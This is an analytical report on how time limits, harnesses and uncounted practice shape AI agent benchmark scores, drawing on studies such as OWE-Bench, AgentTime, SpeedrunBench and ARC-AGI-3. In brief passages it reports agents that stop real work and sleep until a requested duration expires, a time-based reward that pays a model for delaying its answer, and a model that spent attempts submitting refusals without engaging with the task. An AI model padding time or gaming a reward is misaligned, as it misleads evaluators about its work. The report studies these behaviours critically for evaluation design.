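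If development time had counted towards the 120-minute limit, all three systems would have failed the task based on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In this task, the robot sorts eight disks by size and places them on a peg. The finished program takes 16.72 minutes, including the reset, and neither of the other two systems finished within 120 minutes. But one phase of the program's development lasted 45 hours without a single confirmed disk placement.

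The timing comparison is also of little use for jobs that no finished program can do. After ten days of development, the robot still could not plug in an Ethernet cable without an agent's help. The scripted version, which left no decisions to make during the job, failed all four attempts, while a version in which GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the movements succeeded in 10 of 17.

For the charger task, the ACE-CaP Team's figures are complete enough to spread the cost over any number of uses. The program took 2.6 hours, or 156 minutes, to develop with the simulator, and then 1.65 minutes per run. Over $N$ uses, each one costs

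$$1.65 + \frac{156}{N}$$

minutes. That is 17.3 minutes for ten uses, 6.9 for the 30 test runs, and 1.8 for a thousand. Someone with one charger to plug in should do it by hand.

### When only the best run counts

Speedrunners replay a game to finish it as fast as possible, and their practice doesn't count towards the record. *SpeedrunBench*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, applies a similar rule to agents in ten games. The score is the number of frames, the steps in which a game updates, between the start and the goal.

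They give the agent three ways to play:

- In the online setting, the agent looks at the current screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions.
- In the first offline setting, it receives a complete list of button presses from an earlier run. It edits the list, replays the game and learns when the run reached the goal, if it did. It has 200 turns to do this and keeps the fastest run.
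- In the second offline setting, it has the same 200 turns but must find a working run itself.

On the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, GPT-5.6 Sol's online run took 9,498 frames. Eleven agents then tried to improve that run offline, and the best got it down to 8,412. Eight of them also completed the level without an earlier run to start from, all far faster, in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. Fujinuma and colleagues think the agents that started from Sol's run kept too close to its slow route. The other three agents never reached the goal from scratch, so they needed the earlier run to complete the level.

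The score leaves out the practice. If each of the 200 turns had used one run of 1,844 frames, the length of the best run, the practice would total 368,800 frames, about 39 times the length of Sol's online run. Someone would have to play the level 49 times before the short route saved more frames than the practice used. The real total could be higher, because early runs are slower, or lower, because failed runs may end early.

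A cap on turns doesn't necessarily limit practice either. In a further experiment, Fujinuma and colleagues let the agents replay the game up to 200 times within a turn, which would allow up to 40,000 attempts in 200 turns. They found that the number of replays affected the results more than the choice of model did. A cap on total replays, or on total frames played, would limit practice directly.

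The comparison with human records has the opposite problem, because it counts the agent's preparation but not the human's. In the online setting, Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, about four times the human record of 40,435. Opus's total includes the frames it spent finding its way and losing all its Pokémon twice, while the human record leaves out the years of practice by a whole community that produced it. The offline setting offers a closer comparison because it allows the agent to practice. Kimi K3, starting from Opus's run, cut it by 24.4% to about 121,000 frames. That is still about three times the human record, although 200 turns of practice are hardly equivalent to years of human effort.

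### When an entrant changes the limit

A carefully chosen time limit is no use if entrants run the test under a different one. This happened in September 2025 on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Most of the tasks had a five-minute limit. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that seemed to earn first place, but the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task. This gave its agent more time on 75 tasks, the same time on two and less on three.

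Raising the time limit from five minutes to thirty can let an agent that builds tools work faster as well as longer. The invoice script is useless under the five-minute limit but doubles the number of finished files under the thirty-minute limit. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, gained in this way.

Terminal-Bench replaced the score with a footnote, asked for a new submission, and said it believed the company had acted in good faith. A day later OB-1 was back in first place with the correct limits, so the extra time evidently wasn't the only reason it had come first. The announcement gives neither score, so we can't tell how many points the extra time added.

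Terminal-Bench then set out the rule that every entrant must solve the same tasks under the time limits it specifies. The leaderboard page already had a command that ran the test with those limits. After the incident, Terminal-Bench made the rule clearer in its documentation and drew up a checklist for approving submissions. It also planned an optional check for entrants whose results it could reproduce. The case suggests that when outsiders run an evaluation themselves, its organizers should ask what limit each task actually had and compare it with the official one before publishing the score.

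### Tools that the developer supplies

Everyone can use the same limit and still start with different tools. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from the same model on the same day. They don't come from the same setting, however. The lower score is for Astra's maximum reasoning effort and the higher one is for the "high" setting, two steps down. ARC Prize published scores and costs for all six settings, which show how much cheaper the Adapter runs were:

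| Reasoning effort | Score in the Standard harness | Score in the Provider Adapter | Cost saved by using the Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 53% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 44% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 54% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 51% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 34% |

At the same reasoning effort, scores are 36 to 81 points higher with the Adapter than with the Standard harness. Scores depend heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness, but effort has little effect on them with the Adapter.

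The setups differ in how much of its own earlier thinking the model can use. OpenAI described the problem in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again before each move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

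Preparation helps only if the agent can keep what it prepared. If the harness deleted the invoice script after every file, each file would take 21 minutes instead of 6, and writing the script would never be worthwhile. In these games, what the agent prepares is mostly an understanding of the rules. The Adapter preserves that understanding automatically, while the Standard harness keeps it only if the model writes it down.

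A limit on minutes, tokens or dollars would also favour the Adapter. The official score leaves out time and tokens, but ARC Prize reports them separately. Across 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, drawn from the public and semi-private games, the Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. They also cost less at every level of effort in the table.

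ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about whose work the score should include. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, and that a shared, minimal interface gives a fair comparison between companies' models. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. Both positions are reasonable, since a score from the Standard harness helps compare models and a score from customer settings shows what a customer is likely to get. ARC Prize has decided to report both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains what each harness keeps.

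ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs to read the board and search for a route. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, another to predict the guards' patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the real game.

An action count doesn't include any of that programming. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, under different conditions from the human tests. To count all of Astra's tool building, an evaluator would have to time each game from the first screen to the last move, for both Astra and the human testers.

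## Testing whether the stated limit changes the agent's plan

A time limit can change an agent's score even if it never stops a run, because the agent chooses its plan early, based on the limit stated in its instructions. With the long invoice files, for example, an agent should work by hand if it has 15 minutes and write the script if it has an hour.

To measure this, an evaluator has to change the stated limit and the enforced limit separately. Suppose an agent always picks the best plan for the limit it is told, and stops working when that limit is up:

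| | Stopped at 15 minutes | Stopped at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Told 15 minutes | 2 files | 2 files |
| Told 60 minutes | 0 files | 40 files |

Raising both the stated and actual limits from 15 minutes to an hour increases the result from 2 files to 40. If only the actual limit rises and the agent isn't told, the result stays at 2 files, so the extra time alone doesn't explain the gain. If the agent is told it has an hour but is stopped after 15 minutes, it has an unfinished script and no files.

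### The two-by-two design

For a longer task, the evaluator might tell some agents that they have four hours and others that they have eight, then stop half of each group at four hours and half at eight:

| | Stopped at 4 hours | Stopped at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Told 4 hours | The agent plans for four hours and gets them | The agent plans for four hours but could run over |
| Told 8 hours | The agent plans for eight hours and loses the last four | The agent plans for eight hours and gets them |

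Comparing the cells in the left column shows whether planning for eight hours puts an agent ahead or behind after the same four hours of work. An agent that spends its early hours on tools could easily be behind. The right column shows the full effect of the stated limit, including any decision to work longer. The bottom row shows how much an agent gains from the hours after the fourth when it has planned for them.

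The evaluator can fill in this table with fewer than four sets of runs by allowing every run eight hours, saving a copy of the work at hour four and grading both versions. This works because, if an agent can't find out when the evaluation will really stop it, the first four hours are no different whether the run will end at hour four or hour eight. Every agent also gets at least the time it was promised. The method fails if the agent can discover the real cutoff, for instance in a settings file, or if the grader won't accept unfinished work.

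### Six models at eight time limits

Cole and colleagues ran the largest of the tests covered here. Their benchmark, *OWE-Bench*, has eight tasks in software engineering, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing, for a total of 26. For example, agents speed up a database or rebuild machine parts from drawings. Tasks are scored without a pass mark, with 0% meaning no improvement on the starting solution and 100% an estimate of the best achievable result.

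Six models tried every task at eight time limits, from 1/128 of the task's usual limit up to all of it. For a typical task, which allows eight hours, the shortest run was under four minutes. Each model made four attempts per task at the shorter limits and eight at the full one. The stated and enforced limits always changed together. These are the average scores, in percent, at six of the eight limits:

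| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

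Every model does better with more time, but the ranking changes. At an eighth of the full time limit, Astra leads Fable by more than 5 points and Sol leads Opus by 12. At the full limit, Fable leads Astra by 10 points and Opus has caught up with Sol. Doubling the time adds roughly 5 points for the two GPT models at any limit. For the two Claude models, it adds about 2 points at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest.

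The models also differ in how much of their time they use, and in how often the limit actually stops them:

| Model | Time used at 1/128 | Time used at 1/2 | Runs stopped at 1/128 | Runs stopped at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 87% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 98% | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 98% | 75% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 60% | 21% | 0% |
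| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 80% | 62% | 1% |

The figures above 100% arise because the harness checks the time only between turns, so a run can go a few seconds over.

Opus is the most useful case because the limit stopped only 1% of its runs at the shortest setting and none at any longer one. Its score still rises from 2.3% at the shortest limit to 31.6% at half the full limit. Letting the stopped runs continue without telling Opus would have changed almost nothing, so nearly all of the rise must come from the limit stated in its instructions. For Astra, the same sweep can't separate the effect of the stated limit from the effect of being cut off, at least at the short end, because 90% of its runs at the shortest limit were cut off. Some of those might have scored higher with a few more minutes, whatever Astra had been told.

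The GPT models' early lead comes partly from using all the time available. They also started background jobs more often, which let them keep working while a program ran. At the shorter limits, the median GPT run spent 93% to 99% of its time in calls to the model, compared with 32% to 73% for the Claude models. Halfway to the time limit, a typical Claude run had submitted nine versions of its solution, compared with five for a typical GPT run.

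An agent that built helper tools first would produce a curve with the same shape as the Claude curves, slow at first and steep later, but the sweep doesn't show how much time any model spent on helper tools. Differences in speed alone can also change how models rank. *Timely Machine* gave six sizes of the Qwen3 model the same time to play text games. In the game Detective, when the game responded instantly and the budget was about one to two minutes, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion versions because it could fit in more moves. When each action took about 50 seconds, the 32-billion model did best in all four games.

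The tasks also favour long limits. When building the task set, Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent got, on average, two thirds of the way from the starting point to the ceiling. The remaining tasks therefore gave agents plenty of room to use more time. On ordinary work that an agent can finish in an hour, the curves would flatten much sooner.

### Telling Opus it has eight hours instead of four

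Two of the tasks provide a closer test. When the limit was eight hours instead of four, Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges (3.6 to 10.5). No run reached its limit, whether it was four hours or eight. Of the 48 eight-hour runs on each task, 38 finished within four hours on aircraft design and 40 did on storm surges.

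Cole and colleagues again changed both limits at once, so they ran only two of the four cells in the design above. But every agent told it had four hours stopped on its own before the four hours were up, so raising the enforced limit to eight could not have affected those runs. Their results therefore also fill the cell with a stated limit of four hours and an enforced limit of eight, which leaves the stated limit as the only explanation for the gain.

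The experiment has no condition in which Opus expects eight hours but the evaluation stops it at four. Without one, we can't say exactly how much of the gain came from work after the fourth hour. The reported scores don't separate the runs that went past four hours from the rest, but they allow a rough bound on that amount.

On the aircraft task's own scale, where the starting design scores 0.227 and the maximum is 1, the eight-hour runs averaged 0.545, which is 0.111 higher than the four-hour runs. Only ten of the 48 runs passed the four-hour mark. For late work to explain the whole difference, those ten would each have needed to gain

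$$0.111 \times \frac{48}{10} \approx 0.53$$

after hour four, on average. The average eight-hour run improved on the starting design by only 0.32 from beginning to end. Even half the difference would require a late gain of 0.27 per run. The ten long runs may have been unusual, but it is likely that most of the benefit came earlier.

The same calculation is less decisive for storm surges. The eight runs that went past four hours would each have needed to gain 0.41 from late work, while an average run gained 0.50 in total. Late work is unlikely to explain all of the effect, but it could explain much of it. Grading the version that each of these runs had at hour four would show how much late work contributed on both tasks.

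### What Opus did with the extra time

In the aircraft task, the agent has twelve test flights to spend. Cole and colleagues read the transcripts of all 144 Opus runs with four- and eight-hour limits and found that every one used all twelve. The median run submitted its final design 15 to 20 minutes after the last flight, and Opus often had hours to spare. The stated limit changed how quickly Opus used its flights. A further 48 runs with a sixteen-hour limit continued the pattern:

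| Stated limit | Average time worked | When the flights took place | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | The twelfth after 51 minutes | 0.43 |
| 8 hours | 2.5 hours | The twelfth after 79 minutes | 0.55 |
| 16 hours | 8.9 hours | About four times as far apart as with 8 hours | 0.62 |

The flight times are medians. The sixteen-hour runs took place three days after the others, on the same platform and with the same settings. The improvement from eight to sixteen hours is less certain, at 10.8 points with an interval of 2.1 to 19.3.

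So Opus changed its plan, but it's unclear whether it built more or better tools. Agents on this task can write their own physics models, and an agent that spreads out its flights has more time between them to do that, adjust the wings or reread the parts catalogue. The account of the transcripts covers flights and stopping times but not physics models, so it gives no evidence that tool-building caused the higher scores.

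On four other tasks, Opus read its deadline in the first or second step. It stopped when it thought there was too little time left for another change and a full check. When the limit was halved, it left 60% to 67% as many minutes unused, so the margin shrank less than the limit did.

Two of those tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory, nearly fill the left-hand column of the two-by-two table. Cole and colleagues saved copies of the work at several points in each run. Solutions from halfway through a full-length run differed by only 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the final solutions of runs with half the limit. If agents built tools first in long runs but went straight to work in short ones, there would probably be a gap at that point. The comparison combines Opus with Sol, and Cole and colleagues chose it after seeing the data, but it suggests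 that on these two tasks the shorter limit mostly made agents stop sooner.

GLM-5.3, by contrast, barely changed its behavior on the aircraft when the limit rose from eight hours to sixteen. Across 24 runs per limit, it worked for 1.57 hours under the shorter limit and 1.61 hours under the longer one, scored 0.153 and 0.149 respectively, and used its test flights at the same pace. The longer stated limit didn't help because GLM-5.3 stopped after about an hour and a half either way. An evaluator comparing it with Opus would find a wider gap at sixteen hours than at eight, even though neither agent was short of time under either limit.

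Other instructions had less effect on scores. When Cole and colleagues told Opus and Sol to research earlier work before writing code, nearly every run did so, but the runs scored no higher than those told to rely on what the model already knew. Telling agents to check each change carefully made them seven times as likely to resubmit their old solution unchanged, and it didn't raise scores either.

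### One long run or two short ones

An evaluator can also spend eight hours on two four-hour runs and keep the better result. This should work poorly for an agent that builds tools, because it has to rebuild the tool in each run. The agent with the invoice script finishes 40 files in one 60-minute run but only 10 in each of two 30-minute runs, so keeping the better run lowers its score by three quarters. An agent that works by hand drops from 10 files to 5, which lowers its score by only half.

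Cole and colleagues compared one run at the full time limit with two separate runs at half the limit, using Opus and Sol on five tasks for a total of 1,440 runs. The entry from each pair of short runs was whichever solution did better on the cases the agent could test against. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 7.2. One short run alone scored 9.7 points below a long one, and choosing the better of two recovered 4.0 of those points. Choosing by final score would still have left the short runs 3.4 points behind.

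The difference depended on the task:

| Task | Advantage of one long run |
|---|---|
| Training a small language model to read longer texts | 12.7 points |
| Aircraft design | 8.1 points |
| Concrete building design | 7.0 points |
| Filling gaps in satellite images | 0.6 points |
| Arranging a program's functions in memory | 0.1 points |

The last two are effectively ties. Repeated tool-building may be one disadvantage of splitting the time, but so may rereading the documentation, restarting a training run and repeating early mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate their effects.

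Halving the stated limit lowered Opus's score by 0.102 on the tasks' own scale and Sol's by 0.079, and the effect of splitting the time did not differ significantly between the models. Yet Sol used more than 97% of its time in 414 of its 480 short runs, while Opus did so in one of its 716 runs with timing data, long or short. Sol usually worked until its time was nearly gone, whereas Opus chose to finish early, and the shorter limit still lowered its score about as much.

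A follow-up gave agents one more hour to improve a finished building design or memory layout. The extra hour added half a point on average, but the interval of −1.0 to 2.0 includes zero. The new run received only the finished submission, without any notes or helper tools outside it, so the result does not measure the effect of extending the original run by an hour.

### Whether agents can keep to a schedule

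To plan around a time limit, an agent has to predict how long each option will take and notice how much time has passed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested both skills on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. It added a short instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for the full time stated, in minutes or hours, and to do the task as well as it could. Each agent did each task in three separate runs, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one run to the next.

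All three runs of a task had the same enforced limit, which was twice the longest duration requested for that task and was never disclosed to the agent. Only the stated duration changed. The agent was asked to keep working for that duration, so finishing early meant failing to follow the instruction, which would not be the case with a deadline.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in running time for a request 16 times as long |
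|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

With a typical miss of 2.86 times, an agent asked to work for one hour might run for nearly three hours or stop after about 21 minutes. Fable tended to run over on a task's shortest requested time and stop early on its longest. To test whether the harness caused the misses, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Changing the harness had some effect, but the difference between the models was much larger.

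Fable 5.1's poor result seems at odds with *OWE-Bench*, where its successor, Fable 5.2, used 82% to 88% of every limit. The kind of task probably explains some of the difference, because a multiple-choice question leaves little to do once the model has an answer. On five benchmarks with open-ended work, such as building a program or improving an algorithm, the requested time had a much larger effect on how long Fable 5.1 worked. For one algorithm problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

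Fable also tended to think for a long time before first checking the time, and to count its time from that check. During the harness test, when asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15. An agent that does this under a deadline could lose its preparation time without noticing.

An agent can run for the stated time without using all of it productively. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks that required more than answering a question. In 11, Astra was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished, then slept until the time was up. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 3 of 13 such runs.

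Asking agents to work longer usually didn't change the score. Between a task's shortest and longest requested times, which typically differed 16-fold, the score stayed the same on 62% of tasks for Fable, 63% for Sol and 64% for Astra. It rose on 23% to 25% and fell on the rest. Some of these changes will be due to chance, since each agent ran a task only once per requested time. In *OWE-Bench*, by contrast, every doubling of the time raised every model's average score. The results differ at least partly because many *AgentTime* tasks are questions or pass-or-fail jobs that an agent either solves quickly or not at all. On one computer-use task where time did matter, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

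### Forecasts that run too high

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked each agent how long it would take to do a task, then timed a separate run with no time instruction. The forecasts were too long in 83% of cases for Sol, 66% for Astra and 63% for Fable. They were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. Astra is thus much better at filling a given time than at predicting how much time it needs.

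Forecasts like these can affect whether an agent builds a tool. If an agent overestimates every duration by the same factor, it will still correctly estimate how many invoice files justify the script, because the factor cancels out of $c/(h-t)$. But its estimate of the time limit above which building the script beats working by hand, $ch/(h-t)$, grows with the factor. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average. At that rate, an agent would expect the 20-minute script to take an hour and would think the script is worth building only if the limit is above 72 minutes, when the true threshold is 24. With an hour available, it would work by hand and finish 10 files instead of 40. Astra's forecasts were about 1.4 times too long on average, which would put the estimated threshold at 34 minutes.

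The real errors are not so uniform. An agent could overestimate the time needed for coding and underestimate the time for copying, or the reverse. It then needs to be able to tell which of two jobs will take longer, and older models were bad at that in close cases. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested 11 pairs of tasks chosen so that the one that sounded harder was quicker. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 pairs, worse than guessing, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty, though the sample is small.

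In the same study, GPT-5 overestimated how long single tasks would take by a median factor of 6.1, and GPT-4o by 3.6. On six jobs that required tools, such as debugging a project or building a web page, the models' estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Newer agents seem to estimate time better, but Garikaparthi used different tasks and mostly timed single responses, so comparing the figures doesn't measure progress.

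Judging time already spent is easier, as long as agents have access to some kind of clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken. With all the usual evidence available, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07, because agents read file dates and the running times that test programs print. Without timestamps and similar clues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. An evaluator who tests the effect of a stated limit should therefore give every group the same access to a clock and report what that access was.

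### Knowing the deadline or knowing the time left

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes a negotiation experiment in which agents knew their time limit but couldn't see the time. Two copies of GPT-5.1 played a hiring manager and a job candidate, with 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. Each message used up simulated time at the speed of ordinary speech, 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this rule.

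When the agents were told only the total time at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When every message from the opponent also came with the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. The offers were about equally good in both conditions and the conversations were about the same length, but the agents were more willing to accept when they saw the time left.

When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds, the agents made a deal at least 98% of the time. The timed conversations were of comparable length, averaging about seven messages, but even with the countdown the agents failed to make a deal in two thirds of negotiations. Knowing how much time remains helps an agent only if it also knows roughly how long its next message will take.

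If agents in the two-by-two test behave the same way whether they are told they have four hours or eight, the limit may not matter to them, or they may have lost track of the time. Repeating the test with regular updates on the time left helps distinguish these explanations. If the updates make the two groups behave differently from each other, the agents would plan around the limit but couldn't keep track of the time without updates. The updates also change the harness and may help some models more than others, so the resulting scores should be compared only with scores from runs that had the same updates.

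### Training a model to use its time

Developers can also train models to manage a time budget. *Timely Machine* starts with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and first trains it on worked examples in which a larger model solves problems with a timer. It then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on timing as well as accuracy. A late answer earns nothing. A correct answer within the limit earns a fixed reward plus a bonus

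$$\lambda \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the time used, $T$ the limit and $\lambda$ the size of the largest possible bonus. Using half the time earns 71% of that bonus, and using all of it earns 100%. The curve flattens near the deadline so that a few seconds there make little difference. During training, the system also multiplies the model's thinking time by a varying factor before reporting it, to imitate faster and slower computers. The model then has to respond to the reported time and can't rely on habit.

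The trained model, TimelyLM-8B, met short time limits more often than the original model, Qwen3-8B. Given three quarters of the usual time for a problem, it finished on time in 53% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B. The figures were 52% and 36% on the science questions in GPQA, and 56% and 48% on a set of easier mathematics problems. TimelyLM-8B still missed nearly half of the deadlines. It also checked the timer every time, while Qwen3-8B checked it on only about half of the AIME problems, so some of the improvement may come simply from checking the timer.

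Its scores rose much more on machine-learning tasks, where the agent writes and runs code to train a predictor. On one leaf-classification task, accuracy rose from 32% to 94%. Better use of time can't explain all of the improvement, because the training examples also included a large set of data-science exercises.

The bonus rewards a model for delaying its submission, a weakness that the runs in *AgentTime* help illustrate. A model that finds the right answer after a tenth of the time and submits it immediately gets 16% of the bonus, but it would get the full bonus if it waited until the deadline to submit the same answer.

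## Finding preparation in the record of a run

An agent that scores higher with a longer limit, as Opus did on the aircraft task, may have built better tools or just worked longer. An evaluator has to read the transcript to see how the agent spent its time and tell which it was.

That takes a fairly complete record, with the start and end of each step, the command, the result and a copy of any files the agent changed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends including the grader's input, rubric and decision as well, which helps the reader see what work could earn points. The reader can then proceed as follows:

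1. Write down exactly what the grader scores.
2. Divide the run into steps and label each one as preparation, task work, checking or waiting.
3. Record the first scored progress, which is the earliest moment at which the grader would have given the agent any credit if the run had stopped there.
4. For each helper tool, record how long it took to build, how often the agent used it and how much time it saved.

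The labels need definitions that two people can apply in the same way. Preparation has the same meaning as before. Task work means producing or changing something the grader scores, including the time a helper tool spends doing so. Checking means looking for errors without fixing them. Waiting is time when nothing useful happens, such as when the agent is queued for the model or sleeps until its time is up.

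A step's label should depend on what the step does, not on which command the agent used. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One model used the command for submitting answers about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to submit refusals, such as an apology that it couldn't comply. Counting submissions would make it look like the busiest agent in the study, but in at least 30% of its attempts it didn't engage with the task at all.

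### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 60 minutes and a folder of 21 long invoice files. It gets a point for each file whose date and total it records correctly. A *turn* here is one output from the model, usually a command.

| Minutes | Turns | What the agent does | Label | What a second reader might say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2 | Reads the instructions and looks at a file | Preparation | Task work, because every agent has to do it |
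| 2–8 | 3 | Copies the date and total from file 1 by hand | Task work | Same |
| 8–22 | 9 | Writes a script | Preparation | Same |
| 22–25 | 2 | Tries the script on file 1 and gets the wrong total | Checking | Preparation, because testing is part of building |
| 25–28 | 3 | Fixes the script | Preparation | Same |
| 28–48 | 1 | Runs the script on files 2 to 21 | Task work | Waiting, because the model is idle |
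| 48–52 | 1 | Waits for an overloaded server to answer | Waiting | Same |
| 52–58 | 4 | Compares six results with the files and finds a wrong date | Checking | Same |
| 58–60 | 2 | Corrects the date | Task work | Same |

The first reader finds 19 minutes of preparation and the second finds 20. But the first finds 28 minutes of task work and the second only 10, because they disagree about the 20 minutes when the script was running. Under the definitions above, the first reader is right about those minutes, since the script was producing results that the grader scores.

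This disagreement looks much smaller when measured in turns than in minutes. The two readers give the same label to 22 of the 27 turns (81%), but to only 35 of the 60 minutes (58%). Counting turns also overstates preparation, because writing a script takes many short turns and running it takes one long turn. By the first reader's labels, preparation takes up 52% of the turns but only 32% of the minutes.

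The agent makes its first scored progress at minute 8, before it has written any of the script, so the time of first progress is a poor measure of how long preparation lasts. It is still worth recording because it is the shortest time limit at which this run would have scored anything.

The script took 20 minutes to build, from minute 8 to minute 28, if testing counts towards the build. The agent used it on 20 files at 1 minute each, and file 1 took 6 minutes by hand. The estimated saving is therefore

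$$20 \times (6-1) - 20 = 80 \text{ minutes}.$$

Also counting the final check and correction as part of the script's time gives 72 minutes. Both estimates are based on a single file copied by hand, and the agent might have copied the others faster with practice. The agent also couldn't have spent those 80 minutes, because it only had an hour. It would have finished about nine files by hand, so the benefit is better described as twelve more files finished within the limit.

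The procedure works less well when the grader accepts only one final answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's tasks, the agent had to find a secret string, so even a successful attempt had no scored progress until the end. A script that extracts the string is task work and a script for exploring the target is preparation, but an agent often turns one into the other.

### Chess by website and by program

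AI Digest runs the AI Village, where a group of AI agents work on a goal in public for several days. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* describes a week in which the agents tried to play each other on the website Lichess. They clicked in the wrong places, misread the board and blamed bugs in the site. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make a move for 28 sessions in a row. It then switched to Lichess's programming interface, which accepts moves as text commands, and succeeded immediately. Within hours, nearly every agent had switched too.

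Several agents later built programs that repeatedly checked the site for the opponent's moves. Opus finished with 91 moves, only eight of them made through the website. DeepSeek-V3.2's program checked for new moves every 30 seconds and played without help.

If an agent can't make moves by hand, such a program is worth building even for a single move. The agents probably should have built theirs much sooner, but the account doesn't include building times, so we can't tell how much sooner. The number of moves also doesn't measure how well anyone played.

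The account needs checking against the original messages, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it and it comes with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the account, several agents discovered the programming interface independently, but agents who had been stuck for hours succeeded as soon as a human suggested it. If the suggestion came first, the case shows only that agents can build a useful tool when someone points them to it, not that they think of it themselves. A person also helped by solving the site's CAPTCHAs and giving DeepSeek working credentials.

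### Running a company with code

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents a more demanding job and more opportunity to use tools. Each agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and is scored on the cash it has at the end. It works from a terminal, where it can write programs that query the company's database and carry out decisions such as setting prices or buying advertising.

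The strongest agents wrote elaborate programs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one that estimated which customers would cancel, and Claude Fable 5 wrote one that forecast the cash left in the final weeks under different assumptions. But Opus wrote its program on day 231 and Fable on day 469, so these examples provide little evidence about early preparation. Each example also comes from the model's best of three runs.

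Chen and colleagues found that stronger models spent more of their advertising money on the most effective channel, made better cash forecasts and used the word "if" more often in their planning notes than weaker models did. None of these measures records when an agent first built a reusable program, so the results don't show whether building tools early led to more cash.

They also could not show whether writing a program is worth the time under a deadline. An agent may take as many turns as it likes within each simulated week, so doing so uses no simulated time. In the terms used earlier, the clock is paused while the agent builds.

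The best result, $15.8 million, came from a fixed set of rules that never called a language model. Fable's best run finished with $12.6 million and GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million. Chen and colleagues had chosen the settings for those rules by trying many combinations, and the 500 days don't include that preparation. Anyone citing the comparison should check the version, because The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports results from June 2026 in which three models beat the rules, whereas none does in the current paper.

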